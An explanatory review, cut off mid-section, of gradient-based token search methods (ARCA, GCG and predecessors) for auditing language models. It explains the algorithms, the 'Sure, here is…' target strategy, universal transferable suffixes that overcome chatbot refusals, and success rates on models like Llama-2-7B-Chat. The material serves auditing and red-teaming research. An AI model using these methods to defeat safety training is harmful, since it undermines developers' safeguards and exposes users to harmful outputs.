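# Gradient-based token search for auditing language models: how it fares on larger and safety-trained models

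## What token search is and what an auditor wants from it

Gradient-based token search is a family of automated methods for finding an input that makes a language model produce a particular kind of output. The searcher chooses a target output, such as an insult about a named politician or the opening words of an answer the model should refuse to give. A program then changes the input one or a few tokens at a time and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to producing the target. The program uses gradients, numbers computed from the model's weights, to choose which changes to try.

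*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) traces gradient-based token search to HotFlip, a 2018 method for fooling text classifiers. That line of work led to two methods in 2023, ARCA for auditing models and GCG for getting past a chatbot's refusals.

### From a prompt to an output

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text such as whole words, parts of words or single characters. The word "learning" can be one token, but a model more often splits it into "learn" and "-ing" (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can handle. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it in all of the model's later computation.

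Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary will come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing* with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks one of these words, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

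Greedy decoding means always picking the most probable token, in this case "all", so the same prompt gives the same output every time. Deployed chatbots mostly sample instead, which means they draw the next token at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often. A chatbot that refuses a prompt on one run may therefore give a harmful answer to it on the next. An auditor can reproduce a failure found under greedy decoding, but few users encounter that setting.

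The probability of a longer output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In the textbook example "the" has a probability of 0.77 once "all" is in place, so the model continues with "all the" with probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Searches usually work with the negative logarithm of this product. Here it is about 1.08, and it falls towards zero as the output becomes certain. When the output is one that the searcher wants to force from the model, it is the target string, and the number is the token-forcing loss:

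$$L(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *y*₁ to *y*ₘ are the tokens of the target string. Developers minimise a loss of the same form when they train a model on text, but they do it by adjusting the weights. A token search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the prompt instead.

### Why the search is hard

Nobody can try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible ten-token prompts. Testing a billion per second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years. With Llama 3's vocabulary, the count rises to about 10⁵¹.

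Almost none of these prompts produce the behaviour the searcher wants, and a failed prompt gives little information about where to find a better one. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ARCA, lists the sparsity of successful prompts among the main obstacles, along with the computation needed to run a large model even once.

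Token search also can't use the easiest method of improvement, which is to make a series of tiny changes. Someone attacking an image classifier can brighten a pixel slightly, watch the loss fall a little and continue in the same direction. Tokens, unlike pixels, are discrete (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*), so there is no token a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog".

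Embeddings, however, are ordinary numbers, and this is where gradients become useful. The gradient of the loss at a given position is a list of slopes, one for each number in the embedding there. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that number went up by a tiny amount. From the slopes a program can estimate what would happen if it replaced the present token *u* with some other token *v*:

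$$\Delta L \approx (e_v - e_u) \cdot \nabla_{e_u} L$$

The symbols *e*ᵤ and *e*ᵥ are the two embeddings. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, the current token were at (1, 0), and the gradient there were (0.5, −2). The estimated change in the loss would be −0.5 for a token at (0, 0) and −2 for a token at (1, 1), so the program would rank the token at (1, 1) higher.

Measuring the exact effect of every single-token change to a ten-token prompt would take about half a million runs of the model. The gradient takes only one forward and one backward pass, and a matrix multiplication then gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

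Those scores are estimates, because a slope is accurate only near the point where the program measured it, and the replacement token's embedding may be far from that point. The program therefore usually runs the model on the top-ranked candidates, computes their true loss and keeps the best one. It repeats this procedure, often hundreds of times, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best possible prompt.

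Gradient-based search is one of several ways to look for bad prompts. Ben-Tov and Sharif describe alternatives that optimise embeddings freely and then convert them to real tokens, and gradient-free methods that compare the losses of many random variants. People also write prompts by hand, and developers can have a second language model propose them. These prompts tend to read as normal sentences, whereas those from gradient-based search are often gibberish. Casper and colleagues argue that an audit without white-box methods would probably miss the failures that gibberish prompts trigger, because no human tester would think to type such prompts.

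### Base models and safety training

The obstacles to the search depend on how the developer trained the model. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, and its developer has not yet trained it to refuse requests.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model further on example prompts paired with good answers, so that it learns to follow instructions. Some of these answers may be refusals.

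Preference optimisation uses comparisons. A labeller sees two answers to one prompt and marks the better. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin the prompt is a request for help with embezzlement; the accepted answer declines, and the rejected one starts to give instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first uses such pairs to fit a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Zeng and colleagues give the usual formula for the probability that a labeller prefers answer *a* to answer *b*:

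$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

where *r* is the reward model's score. A lead of two points corresponds to a probability of 88%. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but does without the separate reward model.

In adversarial training, the developer runs an attack against the model, collects the inputs that succeeded and trains the model to respond to them safely. This can harden the model against that attack, but Casper and colleagues warn that training on known failures may leave the underlying fault in place.

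A commercial chatbot has normally gone through pretraining, fine-tuning and then preference optimisation, possibly with adversarial training as well. On a base model, a search only has to make the target string more likely than other plausible continuations of the prompt, but on a safety-trained model it also has to make the string more likely than a refusal, which the developer has deliberately made likely. A high success rate on a base model is therefore weak evidence that the search will work on a chatbot, even one built from that model.

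### Auditors and attackers

Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a jailbreak as an attack in which a user tries to get around the restrictions on a system's output. Prompt injection exploits the way applications join untrusted text to a developer's trusted instructions and feed both to the model as one sequence. The untrusted text may come from the user or from a third party who planted it in a web page or document that the model later reads. Token search can produce the wording for either kind of attack. In its best-known form, it looks for a suffix, a string of tokens that goes after a harmful request.

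The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the search produced the unwanted behaviour, under a stated rule for what counts. Researchers use different rules.

An auditor runs the search to find failures before release. Jones and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem. They define an auditing objective, which gives a prompt and its output a high score when the pair shows the behaviour the auditor is looking for. One of their objectives rewards a harmless-looking prompt about a celebrity that leads to a toxic output. Another rewards a French prompt that leads to an English output. To test for something else, an auditor only has to write a new score, without collecting examples or training another model. The score can be wrong, in which case the search will find prompts that score high without showing the failure.

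A developer could also use the same score as a filter to block bad outputs as they arise, either instead of searching for them before release or as well. Jones and colleagues point out that a filter also blocks harmless outputs that the score misjudges, and that these errors can affect some groups of people more than others. Filtering also takes time, which may be unacceptable when the model is giving instructions to a robot or a car. Searching before release avoids both problems, and what it finds may point to failures that the score only partly captures.

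Some uses of token search have little to do with security. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) adapted GCG to look for the answers that a reward model scores highest and lowest. Many of the top-scoring answers were ungrammatical, which matters because reward models are meant to stand in for human judgement.

An attacker can run the same program but needs only one prompt that works on the target system, whereas an auditor wants many failures of different kinds and some idea of what the search has missed. Researchers often attack models to inform defenders. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues used the weights of open models to find suffixes that overcame refusals. They reported that the suffixes also worked on the closed chatbots of the time, including ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, and they informed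 the companies before publishing.

Zou and colleagues could not search on the closed chatbots directly because a gradient-based search needs white-box access, which means access to the model's weights and therefore its gradients. A developer always has this access to its own model and can search on the same weights it is about to release. Someone with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Casper and colleagues found that, as of January 2024, outside audits of proprietary models had publicly reported little more than black-box access. To give auditors more access, they proposed that a developer could let them run their programs on its servers without copying the weights, or invite them to work in a secure room on its premises.

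Without such an arrangement, an outsider can use methods that need no gradients, or search on a surrogate model whose weights are public and try the resulting prompts on the real target. Prompts that also work on the target are said to transfer. Vassilev and colleagues warn that transfer makes open-weight models a practical route to attacks on closed ones.

Jones and colleagues tested ARCA on GPT-2 and GPT-J, base models with 762 million and 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights). How useful token search is to an auditor depends on several open questions. Does it still work on larger models, and on models trained to refuse? Do prompts found on one model work on another, so that searching an open model reveals something about a closed one? What does a reported attack success rate mean for people who use the deployed system?

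## ARCA: searching for a prompt and its output together

An auditor looking for insults about politicians rarely has one particular insult in mind, and a search for a single target string would miss all the others. Jones and colleagues therefore designed ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent) to search for the prompt and the output at the same time.

### From a constraint to a score

The task is to find a prompt *x* and an output *o* with a high auditing objective φ, on the condition that the model really does turn one into the other:

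$$\max_{x,\,o}\ \phi(x,o) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = o$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the text the model produces from *x* under greedy decoding. Without the condition, the program could get a perfect score by pairing any polite prompt with any insult, even if the model would never produce that insult from that prompt.

Since greedy decoding gives one output per prompt, an auditor could search over prompts alone and score φ(*x*, *f*(*x*)). But when the unwanted behaviour is rare, nearly every change to the prompt leaves the output as harmless as before, so the score can't be used to tell which changes help. If the program can also change the output, it can construct one that has the unwanted property and then look for a prompt that leads to it.

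The condition *f*(*x*) = *o* has no useful gradient. A slight change in the model's probabilities usually leaves the most probable token where it was, and now and then it replaces that token all at once. Jones and colleagues replaced the condition with a reward for making the output probable:

$$\max_{x,\,o}\ \phi(x,o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x)$$

The number λ sets the weight of the reward. Raising *p*(*o* | *x*) tends to make *o* the greedy output, and a value above 0.5 guarantees it. This probability is a product with one factor per token, and no factor is larger than 1, so if the product is above 0.5, every factor is too. Each token of *o* is then more probable than all the alternatives at its step combined, so greedy decoding picks it.

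Greedy decoding can also produce an output with a much lower probability. In the textbook example, "all the" has a probability of only 0.34, but greedy decoding produces it because "all" is the most likely first token, at 0.44, and "the" then has a probability of 0.77. Greedy decoding might not produce another output with the same probability, because a different first token could be more likely. ARCA therefore runs the model to check whether *f*(*x*) = *o*, and in practice this often held at probabilities far below 0.5.

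### Ranking replacement tokens

Coordinate ascent means improving one token at a time while the others stay fixed. ARCA uses a gradient to rank the candidates, as three earlier methods did, so that it doesn't have to try every token in every position.

The idea comes from *HotFlip* (2017), in which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues attacked a classifier that read news articles character by character. They used the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible character change, and combined the best changes with a beam search, which keeps several promising sequences of changes at once. The method made the classifier assign the wrong topic with at least 90% confidence to more than nine in ten articles.

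Wallace, Feng and colleagues used the same estimate in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) to find short phrases that work on any input. They averaged the gradient over a batch of texts, used it to rank the whole vocabulary, and then computed the true loss for the top candidates. Adding three words to the start of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

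In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) searched for prompts that would reveal what a model had learned in pretraining. Their method takes the *k* candidates that the gradient ranks highest, runs the model once on each and keeps the best. With a prompt found this way, RoBERTa classified film reviews as positive or negative with 91% accuracy and no fine-tuning, compared with 85% for a handwritten prompt.

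A small example shows why the last step, computing the true score of each candidate, is necessary. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, the current token is at (1, 0), and the gradient of the objective there is (−0.5, 0.2). The aim is now to raise an objective rather than lower a loss, so a positive change is good. The predicted gain is again the difference between the two embeddings multiplied by the gradient:

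| Candidate | Difference from (1, 0) | Predicted gain | Exact gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.6 |
| (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | 1.0 + 0 = 1.0 | −0.1 |

The gradient ranks (−1, 0) first, but moving there would slightly worsen the objective, because (−1, 0) is the more distant of the two candidates and the objective has curved away from the gradient's straight line by that point. A program that runs the model on both candidates, instead of relying on the ranking, chooses (0, 1) and gains 0.6.

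A recent comparison suggests that checking candidate tokens matters a great deal in practice. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran 14 search methods with the same compute limit on four open models released between 2024 and 2026, trying to make the models comply with harmful requests. Their version of HotFlip, which takes the top-ranked token without checking it, did significantly worse than every other method.

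The same comparison limits how much of the methods' performance can be attributed to the gradient. RAL replaces the gradient with random numbers, so its progress depends on testing candidates exactly. Its average rank was about 5 out of 14, close to the roughly 4.5 of GCG, which uses the gradient. PAL, the version of RAL that keeps the gradient, did better than both, with an average rank of about 3. Part of its lead over RAL may come from testing 128 candidates per step instead of 32.

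### One ARCA update

Suppose ARCA has reached token *i* of the output. The score of a candidate *v* is the value of the relaxed objective with *v* in that position:

$$s_i(v) = \phi(x, o_{<i}, v, o_{>i}) + \lambda \log p(o_{<i}, v, o_{>i} \mid x)$$

Here *o* with the subscript "<i" stands for the output tokens before position *i*, and with ">i" for those after it. The log-probability splits into two parts:

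$$\log p(o_{<i}, v, o_{>i} \mid x) = \log p(o_{<i}, v \mid x) + \log p(o_{>i} \mid x, o_{<i}, v)$$

The first part, which Jones and colleagues call the autoregressive term, measures how well *v* follows from the text before it. One forward pass computes it exactly for all candidates.

The second part measures how well the rest of the output follows from *v*. Computing it exactly would require a separate run for each candidate, so ARCA uses gradients to estimate both this part and φ.

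Suppose the prompt is "So long and thanks for", the output is "all the", and ARCA is reconsidering the first output token. A single run gives the exact term for each of the four words in the toy vocabulary: −0.82 for "all", −1.11 for "the", −1.90 for "your" and −2.53 for "that". ARCA has to estimate how probable "the" would be as the next word after each of them, because the run doesn't show this.

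A search that used only the gradient would lose the exact term, because an output token enters the calculation in two ways. First, the program looks up the token's probability in a list that the model computed without using the token's embedding. Second, the model takes that embedding as input when it predicts later tokens. The gradient with respect to the embedding captures only the second effect.

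No tokens follow the last output token, so its embedding doesn't affect any of the probabilities that make up *p*(*o* | *x*), and the gradient of log *p*(*o* | *x*) at that position is exactly zero. A ranking based only on the gradient would therefore score every word equally as an ending. In the example, "the", which has a probability of 0.77 after "all", would score the same as a word that almost never comes there.

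Prompt tokens don't have this problem. The probability *p*(*o* | *x*) is conditioned on the prompt, so it doesn't depend on how likely the prompt itself is, and the gradient accounts for the whole effect of changing a prompt token.

ARCA also computes its gradients in a different place. AutoPrompt takes one gradient, at the token now in the position. ARCA puts several random tokens *v*₁ to *v*ₖ in the position, takes a gradient at each and averages:

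$$\tilde{s}_i(v) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} e_v \cdot \nabla_{e_{v_j}} \Big[ \phi(x, o_{<i}, v_j, o_{>i}) + \lambda \log p(o_{>i} \mid x, o_{<i}, v_j) \Big]$$

The formula omits terms of the complete estimate that depend on the random tokens but not on *v*, because they are the same for every candidate and can't change the ranking. Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging helps because it reduces the noise in the estimate and because slopes from many places describe the objective across the whole vocabulary better than a slope from one place. In the worked example above, the single slope at (1, 0) gave a badly wrong estimate for a token two units away.

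The program adds the exact term to the estimate, takes the highest-ranked candidates, computes the true objective for each and keeps the best. It then moves to the next position. After going through the prompt and the output, it starts again. It stops as soon as the model greedily produces *o* and φ has passed a chosen threshold.

In the experiments, ARCA used 32 random tokens and 32 candidates per update, the most that would reliably fit in memory, and stopped after at most 50 rounds. For an eight-token prompt and a fixed output, it therefore computed at most 12,800 exact scores. Scoring all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary at every update would require about 20 million.

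### GBDA and blended tokens

The second method that Jones and colleagues compared with ARCA, besides AutoPrompt, doesn't swap tokens during the search at all. GBDA, which Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, introduced, keeps a table with one row for each position and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row holds a probability for every token. The model receives a blend of all the embeddings, weighted by those probabilities:

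$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_{v} \pi_{i,v}\, e_v$$

A blend of tokens can change by a tiny amount, such as from 60% "cat" and 40% "dog" to 61% and 39%, so ordinary gradient descent works on it. GBDA also adds random noise at each step (the Gumbel-softmax technique), which makes the blends resemble single sampled tokens. A temperature setting controls how closely they resemble them.

The program must finally convert the blend back to real tokens, and the resulting prompt may not do what the blend did. Guo and colleagues note that some samples fail even when the optimisation has gone well, so they draw repeatedly until one succeeds. This worked against text classifiers, reducing the accuracy of BERT, a widely used model at the time, from 95.1% to 2.5% on a set of news articles.

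Finding a prompt for a given output is a harder test than the classifier attack, because the model has to produce one particular string rather than any wrong label. Jones and colleagues also took the most probable token at each position instead of drawing samples until one worked, which may have reduced GBDA's successes. However, they tried six learning rates for GBDA and made eight parallel attempts in each run.

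### Toxic strings and senators' names

The first experiments fixed the output and searched only for the prompt. Jones and colleagues took online comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic and kept those of one, two or three tokens, which gave 68, 332 and 592 target strings respectively. For each string, they ran every method five times on GPT-2 and GPT-J, with prompts of two to eight tokens. They did not allow the prompt to share tokens with the output, since otherwise a method could succeed by getting the model to repeat the prompt.

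ARCA did best in nearly every setting, and its lead over AutoPrompt was greatest for longer outputs. Since the output was fixed, the autoregressive term did not affect the ranking, and the authors attributed the improvement to averaging the gradients. GBDA succeeded on fewer than 1% of the three-token strings on GPT-2 and found hardly any prompts on GPT-J. Successful ARCA searches took about 2 to 12 seconds on average, depending on the length of the output, and no ARCA or AutoPrompt search ran for more than a minute.

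With three-token outputs, however, every method failed more often than it succeeded. Some failures may have been unavoidable, because GPT-2 may never produce certain strings greedily from any prompt of the permitted length. Jones and colleagues therefore also report a normalised success rate, which counts only the strings for which at least one run of any method found a prompt. For three-token strings on GPT-2, the normalised rate, averaged over prompt lengths, was 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA.

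As an invented example, suppose there are 100 strings, all the methods together reach 50, and an average run of ARCA reaches 29. ARCA's raw rate is 29%, but its normalised rate is 58% because the calculation leaves out the 50 strings that no method reached, including any that a better search would have found. If adding a stronger method raised the number reached to 80, ARCA's normalised rate would fall to about 36% even though ARCA hadn't changed. The normalised rate is a fair way to compare methods within one experiment, but an auditor can't use it to work out how many of a model's reachable failures a search will find.

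The second set of targets was the names of the 100 US senators in office in October 2022. Many of the nonsensical successes were prompts made up of capitalised words, so the researchers also ran a version that allowed only lowercase tokens. The average success rates across prompt lengths were:

| Model | Tokens allowed in the prompt | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (762M) | Any | 72% | 58% |
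| GPT-2 (762M) | Lowercase only | 55% | 30% |
| GPT-J (6B) | Any | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-J (6B) | Lowercase only | 41% | 26% |

GBDA never got above 5%. ARCA's advantage was larger when the restriction left fewer usable prompts. Both methods did worse on GPT-J than on GPT-2, but the models differ in training data as well as size, so either could be responsible.

Some of the prompts revealed real errors. One, in effect a request for a senator from Oklahoma, produced John Cornyn, who represents Texas. Another, about the governorship of Florida, produced Rick Scott, who had already left that office. An auditor with a list of names and no theory about what the model might get wrong could find such mistakes, although a person still had to pick out the meaningful ones from the successful prompts.

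Later work shows that the success of blending tokens depends on the details, so GBDA's poor results don't rule out the approach. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) credits Jones and colleagues as the first to propose auditing a language model by working back from its outputs, but it sets a stricter task. Jones and colleagues accepted any prompt that worked, while Skapars, Manino and colleagues tried to recover the exact prompt, a random sequence of one to ten tokens given to a model with 33 million parameters. Their search could use the model's full list of scores for the next token.

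Their own method, SODA, also works on blends, but it repeatedly pulls the table of weights back towards zero and periodically starts afresh. It recovered 79.5% of the sequences, compared with 11.8% for GCG and 10.1% for ARCA under similar limits on running time. Most of SODA's advantage depended on having the scores. With only 25 tokens of output text to work from, SODA recovered 3.6%, GCG 1.7% and ARCA 1.6%. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison on much larger models, GBDA and another blending method, PEZ, did better than HotFlip but again did worse than the methods that use a gradient to propose swaps and then test them exactly.

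### Letting the output vary

The experiments with fixed outputs left out ARCA's most distinctive feature. To test it, Jones and colleagues searched for harmless prompts that lead to toxic outputs without choosing the outputs in advance. Their objective added up a score for every token:

$$\phi(x,o) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\big(1 - p_{\text{tox}}(x_i)\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{\text{tox}}(o_i)$$

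Here *p*ₜₒₓ is a toxicity classifier's probability that a token is toxic on its own. A result counted as a success if every prompt token scored below 0.01, at least one output token scored above 0.5, and the model produced the output from the prompt under greedy decoding.

Over 200 random starts, ARCA reliably found such pairs on both models, at all the lengths the researchers tried. AutoPrompt never found one. The zero gradient explains the difference. When AutoPrompt changed an output token, it could identify toxic replacements but had no good way to choose one that the model was likely to generate after the prompt.

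ARCA also found some French or German prompts with English outputs, while AutoPrompt again found none. ARCA failed more often on this task than on toxicity, and the researchers suspect that outputs in a different language from the prompt are harder to find.

These results show that the autoregressive term is necessary for a joint search of this kind. They are less informative about how often GPT-2 responds to innocent questions with abuse, because the objective scores each word separately. A prompt made of harmless words counts as non-toxic even if it is offensive as a whole.

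The researchers used this crude score because, when they put neural toxicity classifiers directly into the objective, the program found text that the classifiers rated as toxic but that was not. A classifier is itself a neural network that fails on some inputs, and a search that tries thousands of candidates to raise its score is likely to find such inputs. Scoring single tokens leaves less room for this. It also takes little computation, since the program can calculate every token's score once, before the search begins.

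Even so, many of the pairs were hard to read. To get more usable ones, Jones and colleagues required the prompt to begin with fixed words, such as a celebrity's name followed by "is a", and added a term to the objective that rewards fluent prompts:

$$\phi_{\text{perp}}(x) = \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{i=2}^{m} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

This is the average log-probability that the audited model assigns to each prompt token given the tokens before it. With these changes, ARCA found hundreds of prompts that led GPT-2 to make toxic statements about celebrities. An auditor would want to know about these failures, but the prompts were still odd strings of words that few users would type.

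### More natural prompts on the larger model

The prompts for GPT-J read more naturally than those for GPT-2, even without the fluency term. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 prompts at each length from two to eight tokens that led to two-token toxic outputs. They then measured the prompts' log-perplexity under a third model, GPT-3. Log-perplexity is the average negative log-probability per token, and it is lower for more natural text.

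GPT-J's prompts had the lower log-perplexity at every length. The gap averaged 1.8, ranged from 0.6 to 5.0, and was widest for short prompts. If the logarithms are natural, a gap of 1.8 means that GPT-3 assigned each token of the GPT-J prompts about six times as much probability on average.

One possible explanation is that a better language model makes more use of its prompt's meaning, so a prompt has to make some sense to produce an insult. If that is right, searches on better models should find failures closer to what real users would type, and be more useful to an auditor. But this compares two base models with different training data. Neither had safety training, which might change what a successful prompt looks like.

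### What a failed search leaves open

Anyone with the same model can run a prompt that ARCA finds and see the result. But ARCA can't certify that a model lacks a failure, because an unsuccessful search shows only that the method didn't find one. Jones and colleagues list this among the problems they leave unsolved.

Only an exhaustive search would settle the question, and only for prompts of a given length. A determined auditor could try all of GPT-2's about 2.5 billion two-token prompts, but not all of its eight-token prompts.

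Skapars and colleagues list three explanations for a failed search in their task: no such input exists, it has a different length, or the search missed it. To measure how often the method misses, they suggest first testing it on inputs known to exist. SODA found about 90% of random four-token inputs within 1,000 iterations, so a search of that length would have about a 90% chance of finding a four-token input of that kind if one existed.

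That reasoning holds only if the hidden input is similar to the ones in the test. A prompt that triggers a rare failure may be much harder to find than a random sequence. ARCA's experiments with toxic strings had no such check, because nobody knew which of the 592 three-token strings GPT-2 could be made to produce.

Jones and colleagues mention several other limits. ARCA needs white-box access, and the auditor has to fix the lengths of the prompt and output beforehand. Some failures also don't fit into a single prompt and output, or into any score an auditor knows how to write. One example would be a model that gradually gives bad advice over a long conversation. The researchers present ARCA as an addition to existing ways of testing a model, none of which can reliably find every failure alone.

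## GCG: searching for a suffix that overcomes refusal

Jones and colleagues ran ARCA on base models. A chat model, by contrast, receives the user's text inside a fixed template. The template usually starts with a system prompt containing the developer's instructions, followed by a label for the user's turn, the user's text, and a label that marks the start of the answer. The user controls only their own text, so template tokens always come between the suffix and the answer.

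The developer has also trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Zou and colleagues note that earlier researchers had tried automatic search against such models without finding a reliable attack. Their method, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), worked well enough that most later token searches build on it.

### Why the target is the opening of an answer

The searcher has to choose a target string. A complete harmful answer would be a poor choice, because a request has many possible answers and the model may assign the chosen one a very low probability. It would also tie the search to one request, but Zou and colleagues wanted a suffix that works on many.

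They therefore targeted only the first words of a compliant answer, a short agreement that restates the request. If the request is for a phishing email, the target is "Sure, here is a phishing email". The search does not constrain the text after that.

The rest of the response tends to follow because the opening becomes part of the text that the model continues. If the opening agrees to the request and names the task, the most likely continuation is usually one that carries out the task. This is an intuition about how chat models behave, and it sometimes fails.

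Targeting the opening also makes the search easier. If the model gives "Sure" a probability of one in a thousand as its first token, the loss on that token is about 6.9. Once the search reduces the loss below about 0.7, "Sure" has a probability above one half and greedy decoding will pick it.

Restating the request in the target rules out most suffixes that make the model agree to do something else. If the target were only the word "Sure", a suffix with instructions to forget the request and tell a joke would also make it likely.

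### One step of GCG

GCG minimises the token-forcing loss and may change only the suffix. In the original experiments the suffix had 20 tokens, and each step went as follows:

1. Run the model forward and backward once, which gives a gradient at every suffix position.
2. At each position, use the gradient to rank the whole vocabulary and keep the best 256 tokens. This gives a pool of 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible one-token changes.
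3. Draw 512 changes from the pool at random.
4. Run the model on each of the 512 changed suffixes and compute its exact loss.
5. Make the suffix with the lowest loss the new suffix.

The program repeats this 500 times, so it computes about 256,000 exact losses for one suffix.

GCG uses the gradient only to choose which changes enter the pool. Within the pool, the token ranked 256th at its position is as likely to be tested as the token ranked first. The published algorithm also compares the 512 candidates only with each other. If all of them are worse than the current suffix, it still moves to the best of them, and the loss rises in that step.

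AutoPrompt differs only in that it picks a position first and tests replacements just there. Suppose the best change at position 3 would lower the loss by 0.1 and the best change at position 14 would lower it by 0.6. If AutoPrompt picks position 3, it can lower the loss by at most 0.1 in that step. GCG can find the better change at position 14, but it tests only about 26 candidates per position on average and has about a one in ten chance of testing any particular change in the pool.

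ARCA also works on one position at a time. Unlike ARCA, GCG doesn't average gradients, and with a fixed target string it doesn't need the autoregressive term. Zou and colleagues suggested that a version of ARCA that considers all positions at once might outperform GCG, but they did not build one.

### One suffix for many requests

An attacker would prefer a suffix that works on any request. To find one, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for several requests, all followed by the same suffix *s*:

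$$L_{\text{total}}(s) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} L_j(x_j, s)$$

Here *x*ⱼ is the *j*th request, and each request has its own target string. The program limits the norm of each request's gradient, then adds up the gradients in the same way. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the current ones, which gave better results than starting with the full set.

The sum can also run over several models. If the models share a tokenizer, their gradients cover the same list of tokens, so the program can add them. Zou and colleagues used this method with Vicuna and Guanaco models to produce the suffixes they tried on closed chatbots.

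Summing the loss over several requests can hide a lack of progress on the hard ones. If one request has a loss of 0.5 and another a loss of 3, a change that lowers the first by 0.4 and raises the second by 0.2 improves the total, even though the suffix now does worse on the harder request. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a weakness of GCG-based methods. Its method, BOSS, adds a loss that focuses on the hard requests when it chooses between suffixes. It also replaces one long search with many short searches and continues only the promising ones.

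### The original results

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark, AdvBench, with two parts. One has 500 harmful strings of 3 to 44 tokens, and the search succeeds only if the model outputs the string exactly. The other has 500 harmful requests, and the search succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply, which a human sometimes had to judge.

They tested two chat models with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna-7B and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. For the exact strings, the searched tokens made up the whole user message. For the requests, they followed the request as a suffix. The success rates were:

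| Model | Method | Exact string | Single request | 25 requests, one suffix | 100 new requests, same suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Vicuna-7B | PEZ | 0% | 11% | 4% | 3% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PEZ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
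| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

Exact strings are the cleanest test of the search because nobody has to judge the output. AutoPrompt and GCG had the same number of steps and candidates, so the gap between their results shows how much considering every position at once matters. The two methods perform almost equally on requests to Vicuna, because nearly any competent search worked on that model.

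Surprisingly, one shared suffix worked on 84% of new requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, while separate searches for single requests succeeded on only 56%. Adding requests one at a time may have given the shared search a head start. In *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024) later gave GCG a similar head start by beginning each search from a suffix that had already worked on an easy request. This raised the success rate on the same model from 54% to 68% and cut the average number of steps from 510 to 64. The 84% figure also comes from a single suffix, so another run might have found a better or worse one.

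These results are dated, since both models are from 2023. Later work found similar rates for single requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Jia and colleagues measured 54%, and Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured 52% in *SlotGCG*.

Results on the next generation of Llama models disagree. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that 500 steps of GCG succeeded on only 5% of requests to Llama-3-8B, compared with 77% for a Mistral model, and attributes the difference to Meta's safety training. Jeong and colleagues got 56% on Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies used different Llama versions and different judges. Jeong and colleagues also checked the answers during the search and stopped at the first one that GPT-4 judged harmful, which gives each request many chances to count as a success.

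### Changing the search step

Many later methods keep GCG's loss but change how the program moves from one suffix to the next. The simplest change is to update several tokens at once. Jia and colleagues took the seven best one-token changes from each batch and merged the best two, then the best three, and so on up to all seven. The program computed the loss of each merged suffix and kept the one with the lowest loss. On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, this raised the success rate from 54% to 72%. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) also changes several tokens per step, but uses the gradient to choose their positions, which avoids the extra loss calculations.

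Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, carried over part of the gradient from earlier steps:

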